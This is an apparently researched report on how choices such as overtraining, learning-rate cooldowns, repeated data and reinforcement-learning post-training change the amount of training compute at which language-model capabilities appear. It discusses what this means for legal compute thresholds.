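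Developers now train many models at well above the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, Meta's Llama 3-70B had 214 tokens per parameter and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had 554. DeepSeek-V3 had 400, counting only the parameters it uses for each token. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an analysis from August 2025, puts recent models with downloadable weights at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Their ratio had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. By the corrected formula, training at 20 times the optimal ratio takes about twice as much compute to reach the same performance. However, Llama 3.1-405B, a large model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, had only 39 tokens per parameter.

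Legal thresholds count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. A developer who overtrains uses more of the compute that counts in order to save compute that doesn't. The imaginary company Alder did this when it trained 60 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. An imaginary rival, Cedar, trains 213 billion parameters on 3.7 trillion tokens of the same data. By the formula, Cedar's model reaches the same loss with about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. Only Alder's model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, though Cedar's is just as good and differs only in needing more compute to run.

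### Step size, batch size and other settings

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses for a training run, unlike parameters, which the model learns. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update. Weight decay keeps the parameters from growing too large. The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters, and for years nearly everyone used one called AdamW.

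Poor settings can waste compute and mislead researchers about how models scale. Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law in which the optimal model size grew as C^0.88. A developer following it with ten times the compute would build a model 7.6 times larger. Under the Chinchilla law, in which size grows as C^0.5, the model would be only 3.2 times larger and the rest of the compute would go to training on more text. The earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

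Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two laws disagreed. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, started with a method close to Kaplan's, and changed it step by step. These are their results on a large collection of web pages:

| Method | Exponent for optimal model size |
|---|---|
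| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.84 |
| Also count the operations in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate in the course of each run | 0.57 |
| Keep the learning rate constant, but tune it, the batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size | 0.50 |

The first correction changes only how compute is counted. Leaving out the last layer understates the compute by about 90% for the smallest models and about 10% for the larger ones. The second concerns warmup, the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used the same long warmup for every model, and the small ones had barely finished it by the time their training should have stopped. The last correction matters because a batch size that suits a large model leaves a small one with only a few hundred updates.

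Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, but made little difference at the largest, about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. This is mildly reassuring for thresholds a million times higher, because leaving out the last layer hardly changes the FLOP count of a very large model, and imperfect settings seem to do less harm in large runs. But developers can rarely afford to repeat a large run, so they choose its settings by extrapolating from small runs, and a mistake in the small runs can lead them to build a large model of the wrong size.

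### Smaller gains from better optimizers

Inventors of new optimizers have often reported that theirs reach the same loss as AdamW 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that these comparisons had been unfair to AdamW. They changed only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe taken from GPT-3, and a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW because nobody had tuned AdamW.

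The team then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved. They measured each optimizer's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the optimizer had used. No speed-up exceeded 1.4. The best optimizers, such as Muon, adjust whole tables of parameters together instead of each parameter separately. They were about 1.3 times faster than AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up in test scores. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on a set of benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98.

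Wen and colleagues projected that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but a follow-up with a modified Muon suggests that this was too pessimistic. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon again saved about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but a version that holds the overall size of each parameter table fixed saved 20 to 30%, and the gap grew as training went on. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to other data, AdamW would need about twice as much text to make up that difference. But the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, so some of the gain may again come from tuning.

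How much of this benefit a developer gets in practice depends on the compute used by the optimizer itself, which the rule C ≈ 6ND leaves out. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small models. Muon did better in every main comparison when both had the same amount of data, but AdamW reached a given result sooner on language because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut this overhead to under 10% with better programming. In the small-model tests, Muon was also more sensitive to the choice of settings. With settings drawn at random from a prepared list, it fell 13.7% short of its best result on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

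Hyperparameters also affect how much a model gains from later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports a further experiment that pretrained nine versions of a one-billion-parameter model, using three levels of weight decay and three learning rates, and fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, more weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning.

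### The last fifth of a run

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, toward the end of training. Large updates help the model make progress early on but also keep it from settling into a good solution. The older method, called a cosine schedule, lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run. The newer method keeps it constant for most of the run, then lowers it quickly in a final cooldown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the new standard for large-scale pretraining, with the cooldown taking up the last 10 to 20% of training steps.

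The loss falls abruptly during the cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared the two schedules on a model with 210 million parameters. With the constant learning rate, the loss stayed well above the cosine run's until the cooldown began, then dropped to match it. Extending the cooldown beyond about 20% of the run improved the loss little further, and in a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps nearly matched the cosine schedule. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), which studies only the cooldown, also uses 20%.

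The team then trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Its scores on some benchmarks rose when the cooldown started, although scores on others did not track the loss. They kept the mixture of text the same throughout, so the rise must come from the lower learning rate. Developers often switch to better or more specialised text during the cooldown, as Meta did for Llama 3, which may make the rise larger.

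In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models of two sizes trained without a cooldown ended with losses 0.071 and 0.127 higher than the best models trained with a falling learning rate. Under the Chinchilla formula, gaps of that size would be equivalent to a two- to fourfold difference in compute for an optimal run of 10^21 FLOP. This estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to models trained on different text, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone testing a model halfway through training.

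Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a cooldown over the last fifth. The cooldown starts at 9.6 × 10^24, shortly before the run crosses the European threshold. A test at 9.5 × 10^24 might find no sign of a dangerous skill that the finished model has. The developer could also copy the model at 8 × 10^24, give the copy a cooldown of 1.5 × 10^24, and stop at 9.5 × 10^24 with most of the cooldown's benefit. An unfinished model's score is therefore a poor guide to what its developer could have at the same FLOP count a few days later.

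Comparisons between partly trained models can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during the final learning-rate decay, sometimes more than once, so an optimizer that was ahead mid-run could finish behind.

### When more pretraining makes a worse model

In the examples so far, training on more text always helped, though less than using a larger model would have. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which it did harm. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies got steadily better with more text. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3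 trillion, and more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It was no better than a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

By the rule of thumb, the weaker finished model had used more training compute, about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP compared with 1.4 × 10^22.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a model becomes more fragile as pretraining goes on. They trained much smaller models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The models with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some amount of pretraining, the damage from this outweighs the benefit of the extra text.

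This probably affects few large models today. The team saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Epoch AI reports for recent open-weight models. In OLMo-1B, the decline appeared at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the advantage of their overtrained models somewhat but did not remove it.

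The amount of text may not be the main cause. The learning rate fell throughout OLMo-1B's run, so the copies trained on more text had also reached a lower learning rate, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments on the smaller models avoided this by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters and a separate cooldown. The amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped when the cooldown began. They argue that the falling learning rate leaves a model in a state where small changes to its parameters have large effects, but they don't claim to have proved it.

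If they are right, the phase that most improves a model's scores before fine-tuning also makes the model easier to damage afterwards. The models without a cooldown in the 2026 study fit this account. They scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower than the best of the others after pretraining, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, which preserved more of the original ability in Rofin and colleagues' experiments.

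### Which choices move arrival the most

The effects can be ranked, roughly, by how much compute a developer would need to make up for each one.

| Choice | Compute needed to make up for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the optimal parameters, ten times the tokens | About 5 times | Formula, extrapolated far beyond its data |
| Stopping before the cooldown | Perhaps 2 to 4 times | Rough conversion from losses at two model sizes |
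| Text per parameter at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio | About 2 times | The same formula, closer to its data |
| A badly chosen learning rate | Up to 2 times | 100 million parameters; probably less in large runs |
| Harm from extreme overtraining | Up to 2 times | OLMo-1B; not seen at 7 billion parameters |
| AdamW instead of a better optimizer | 1.1 to 1.4 times | Up to 1.2 billion parameters |

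Multiplying all of these effects together would overstate the difference, because a company that can afford 10^25 FLOP will normally tune its learning rate and finish its cooldown. Among competent developers with similar data, most of the difference comes from how they divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. At the ratios now common, that difference is about twofold. It could reach fivefold if one developer wanted a model that was very cheap to run and another was willing to pay for a large one.

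Nearly all of these choices make a capability appear at more compute than it would in the best possible run. This matters when lawmakers base a threshold on existing models. If those models are overtrained and gain a dangerous skill at 10^25 FLOP, a company that trains a larger model on less text might reach the same skill at 5 × 10^24. The threshold would have to be below 5 × 10^24 to catch both, and better algorithms lower that figure over time. Repeated data also complicates the calculation, because the formula assumes that every token is new.

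## What does repeating data do to when a skill appears?

Developers often train on some of their data several times, and each full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Repetition will probably become more common, because text is growing scarce relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year.

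The rule C ≈ 6ND counts a token each time the model reads it, so repeated text uses as much compute as new text. The model usually learns less from repeated text, so a skill appears at a higher FLOP count. On some tasks, however, repetition has made a skill appear earlier, or produced one that fresh data did not produce at all.

### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

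D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D′, the effective data, is the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. It replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it at about 15.

With four epochs, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7U, so four passes through a dataset are worth about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. With 40 epochs, R is 39 and D′ is only about 15U. D′ never exceeds 16U, no matter how many epochs are added.

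The imaginary company Alder trained a model with 60 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The table shows what would happen if Alder had less text and repeated it to reach the same total.

| Different tokens | Epochs | Effective tokens | Compute for the same result with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | 1 | 40 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 37 trillion | 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP |
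| 2.5 trillion | 16 | 26 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 15 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

All four runs use 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. But a rival with 15 trillion fresh tokens could match the last run using little more than half the compute set by the threshold.

The four-epoch figure has good support. In the study's largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. The 40-epoch figure is probably too high. When the team trained models for 44 epochs, the loss on new text began to rise partway through. This is overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on other text. The formula can't represent overfitting because D′ never falls. Kim and colleagues also point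 out that the study excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats more directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. The second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data, but the value fell quickly after that. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it reached half after about ten epochs. The older formula gives a halfway point of about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

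These models had at most 361 million parameters, and Chai and Xiong trained them without weight decay, a technique that makes repetition less harmful. The true figure for a large, well-trained model may therefore lie between the two estimates.

The best number of epochs also depends on how much text the model has for its size. With 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion parameters. When the researchers gave larger models proportionally more web text, it stayed near four at every size.

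Repeating even a small amount of text can waste a substantial share of training compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and the rest from a small pool that they repeated. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, somewhere between 100 and 150 for a model with 344 million parameters. At that point, the model was no better than one trained on fresh text with two-thirds of the compute. The share of compute wasted grew with model size, from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million, though these percentages rest on a curve fitted to only six runs.

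### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, and the lowest loss was about 3.75.

Part of the remedy was stronger regularisation, a general name for measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this change, larger models kept improving, and their losses followed the curve

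L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. An extremely large model would therefore approach a loss of 3.43. The team did better still with ensembles, in which several separately trained models average their predictions. With ever more models of ever greater size, the loss would approach 3.17.

The usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. Both figures describe limits that no real model reaches. The best single model the team trained did as well as the usual recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. The best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much. The advantage persisted on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest the team tried.

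Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but one small model can keep most of its benefit. The team used eight models with 300 million parameters each to write new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Other methods may add a little more. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that extra training on text with random parts hidden is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

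R* therefore depends partly on how developers train their models, and better methods can make repeated text more useful. But these methods use a lot of compute. A compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens would need a model with about 10 million parameters and 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Kim and colleagues' regularised model with 1.4 billion parameters went through the text eight times, using about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much. A developer short of text can thus reach a skill it previously couldn't, but it will have crossed a compute threshold much earlier than a developer with plenty of text.

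### Arithmetic that models learned only through repetition

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found cases in which repetition had the opposite effect. In one experiment, they trained models with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to 1 million and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Every model used the same compute because each saw 600 million examples, including repeats, and only the number of different examples varied.

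| Different examples | Average times seen | Models at least 50% accurate | Models 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million or fewer | 60 or more | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Models that saw fresh examples throughout learned nothing useful and almost always answered zero. Even with more training, up to 2 billion examples, none of the 19 models with unlimited data learned the task, compared with five of the 19 that had 100 million different examples. Models that saw the same examples too many times also failed, because they memorised them.

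Charton and Kempe then mixed a small, randomly chosen set of examples, repeated often, with a stream of fresh ones. With a suitable set of 2.5 million repeated examples, 58% of the models learned the multiplication task almost perfectly. On a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, repeating carefully chosen examples worked little better than repeating random ones. The benefit seems to come from repeating exactly the same examples, whatever they contain.

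On a third task, repeating examples partly made up for a network's small size. In earlier work, networks needed eight layers to learn to find the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 10 × 10 matrices. Four of 30 four-layer networks trained on repeated examples learned to do it, while none of the five trained on fresh examples did.

### How repetition shortens the wait

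In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain how repetition could have this effect. They studied a simple task in which a model reads a sequence of T random tokens, each made of d numbers, and must apply a fixed calculation to the last one. The other tokens don't affect the right answer, so the model has to learn both which token to use and what to calculate.

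At first the model spreads its attention evenly. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the last one gets about 0.2% of the attention, and the rest goes to noise. The model therefore learns the calculation very slowly. It also learns nothing about which token to attend to, because attending to the last token doesn't improve the answer until the calculation is at least partly right. The loss hardly changes during this time.

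Eventually the model learns the calculation well enough that paying more attention to the last token lowers the loss, and training shifts attention toward that token. This reduces the noise, so the model learns the calculation faster, which makes attention to that token even more useful. This feedback makes the loss drop suddenly.

The length of the plateau before the drop is roughly proportional to T√d. If the important token appears B times in each sequence, it starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau is about 1/B as long.

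Repetition across examples, which is closer to what Charton and Kempe did, works less directly. Suppose the same token is the important one in a fraction p of all examples. The model soon learns the calculation for that one token, and this is enough to start drawing its attention to the right position. It can then learn the calculation for other tokens with much less noise. The plateau becomes shorter by a factor of

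√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

If d is 64 and a quarter of the examples share a token, the factor is about 2.1.

The researchers also tested ordinary small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a task of recalling pairs of items. Repetition within a sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon, even though the test contained no repeats. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent item. The head start was also temporary in the simple task, where training on varied data worked better in the long run.

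Baherwani and colleagues traced sudden skills in the Pythia language models to changes in attention. In a separate synthetic task, they nudged a model's attention toward the correct pattern from the start, and the plateau nearly disappeared. This further supports the idea that the delay comes from learning where to attend. However, they did not vary repetition, and nobody has shown that attention is what made Charton and Kempe's multiplication task so hard.

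### Grokking

Repeating data can also make a skill appear extremely late. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and appears to have finished learning, but much later begins to solve new examples. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small networks trained on small sets of artificial problems (*Grokking*, 2022). Some networks went from guessing to perfect scores on unseen problems well after they had overfitted. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training to do this.

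Studies of grokking often run for hundreds or thousands of epochs. A network tested soon after it had memorised its examples would show no general skill, though continued training on the same data would produce one. Charton and Kempe's results look similar, but their models used millions of examples and showed no long delay between memorising and generalising.

Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused it in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and removed it from the artificial problems where it was first seen. They attribute it to the overall size of a network's parameters. Networks can fit their training examples over a wide range of parameter sizes but do well on new examples only in a narrower range, so a network may memorise first and reach the narrower range much later.

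Large language models usually see most of their text only once, which makes this kind of delay less likely. But in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) argue that a local version occurs in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints and found that benchmark scores often rose after the loss on related training text had levelled off. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for common-sense questions.

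This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than that from the classic experiments. The researchers sorted test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and plotted each group separately, so the sorting partly produces any sudden rise within a group. As they acknowledge, a text's loss can also level off before the model has seen that text, so "memorised" has a looser meaning here.

### What carries over to large models

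The delay from repetition probably carries over. It appears in ordinary language models across a wide range of sizes, and it occurs because a text contains only so much to learn. Its size beyond four epochs is uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest comparison used 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the European threshold.

It is harder to judge whether repetition would make skills appear earlier in a large model. Web text already contains many quotations, copied passages and duplicated code, so large models may already be getting much of the benefit, as Charton and Kempe suggest. If so, adding more repetition would help far less than it did in the multiplication task, where the baseline data had almost none.

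The clearest recent evidence at a larger scale comes from fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to problems. With 51,200 updates either way, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on difficult mathematics and science questions after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200 solutions. Neither run can have used more than about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a few millionths of the European threshold.

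Much of the gain may have come from the model learning to finish its reasoning, which it did in only 24% of attempts after one epoch but in about 89% after 32 epochs. The underlying mathematical ability may have changed much less than the score, but the difference in score is still real for someone testing what the model can do.

Concentrating the data can matter in pretraining too. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorized almost none of them, even after 16 times the normal amount of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy climbed steadily above a share of roughly 30%. They found similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a simple task of calculating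 slopes.

The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever lowers the overall loss most. Showing the model fewer facts, each more often, made the remaining facts worth storing. Larger models start to learn such facts at a smaller share of the training data, so the problem should become less severe with scale.

Developers near today's thresholds have little need to repeat general text heavily. By the Chinchilla formula, an optimal run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Specialised text is much scarcer, and regulated capabilities such as expert help with biological weapons may depend on it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating specialised text within a larger mixture of web pages. The best number of passes was about five for mathematics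 and lower for code, medicine and Wikipedia. This number rose slightly with model size when the total amount of text grew in proportion.

Kim and colleagues continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on the text several times, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. A developer with a small collection of specialised text may therefore gain a skill that seemed to require a much larger collection, and at this scale the extra compute would barely change how close the model is to a legal compute threshold.

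## How much can post-training and run-time computing advance a capability?

Competent developers' choices about model size and training text shift the amount of training compute at which a capability appears by a factor of perhaps two to five. Post-training can shift it further, and uses far less compute. The largest gains have come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Since 2024, developers have used this method to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

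### Sixteen attempts at a problem

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists this as one of three main methods of post-training, along with fine-tuning on good examples and training on people's preferences between answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. The model receives 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 attempts at each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next step is to compare each attempt with the others at the same problem:

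advantage = (r − m)/s

Here m is the mean reward of the 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. If four of them are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that never succeeds by chance therefore can't improve through this training.

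Reinforcement learning can use much less compute than pretraining because the model writes far less text than it reads in pretraining. As a rule of thumb, writing a token and then training on it takes about eight floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 160 billion tokens and about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning adds about 2%.

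The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from predicting text. This is partly because a long attempt at a problem may yield only a single "right" or "wrong."

Post-training can still add a lot of ability, because a pretrained model already has much of the knowledge it needs but uses it unreliably. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 88% to 97% raises the chance of finishing from 8% to 54%. Reinforcement learning also teaches the model to use much longer reasoning well, so extra computing at run time improves its results further.

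### Small budgets and large jumps

In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raised three issues with using training compute to measure capability. Some training adds much more capability per FLOP than other training. Developers also use compute for work that the usual total leaves out, and tools and run-time computing raise a model's capability after training ends.

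The evidence for the first issue comes from two comparisons. One is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, the company's first reasoning model, at o1's highest reasoning setting. The other tracks DeepSeek's R1-Zero over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Test | Before | After | Extra compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% |
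| GPT-4o and o1 | MATH Level 5, school competition problems | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% |
| R1-Zero, start and end | AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition | 10% | 71% | 3.75% to 20% |

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by using the same compute for more pretraining. This is consistent with the corrected Chinchilla formula, under which 10% more compute lowers the loss of an optimal 10^25 FLOP run by less than 0.002.

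The compute shares are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate a best guess. Ord suggests that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than their base models. For R1-Zero, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at one-fifth of pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours of chip time. Chip hours and FLOP measure different things, but a fivefold gap is large for a model whose developer published unusually full details.

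The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also combines the effects of two changes, since o1 had extra training and spent longer on each question. In 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Better evidence on that last point came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's own. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A chart of pretraining loss against the finished models' abilities can therefore separate what pretraining contributed from what came after.

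These are the figures from Kaplan's charts, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and, in more detail, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
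| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so Claude's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Within each company, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, as they would if they shared a base model, but their scores are 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4.5's pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

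The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online note on the method, says that it uses item response theory, a technique from the design of school examinations. In the standard form of that theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Fitting all the scores together puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

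Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch AI's public version gives Claude 3.6 Sonnet 134.3, with an error range from 129.9 to 138.7, so the step from 3.5 to 3.6 could be noise. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is far too large to be noise. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a more serious problem, which is that nobody has shown that a point at the bottom of such a scale represents the same improvement as a point at the top. The index can therefore rank these models, but it can't measure how much more dangerous one is than another.

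These results limit the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss have about equal skill, which held for models that had only been pretrained. For finished models, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Reinforcement learning may also explain part of a wider speed-up in AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models account for that change, and that the slope of Anthropic's trend doubled only in late 2025. That might be because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others attribute the second speed-up to AI coding agents that help build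 new models, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Putting a price on the gain

To compare these gains with a legal threshold, we need to express them in units of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to do this. The method applies an improvement to a model trained with compute C and measures the new score. It then estimates C′, the training compute needed to reach that score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

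Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the pretraining. Toolformer then beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On general question answering, Toolformer didn't beat GPT-3, but it did beat a model smaller than GPT-3 that took about seven times as much compute to train as Toolformer.

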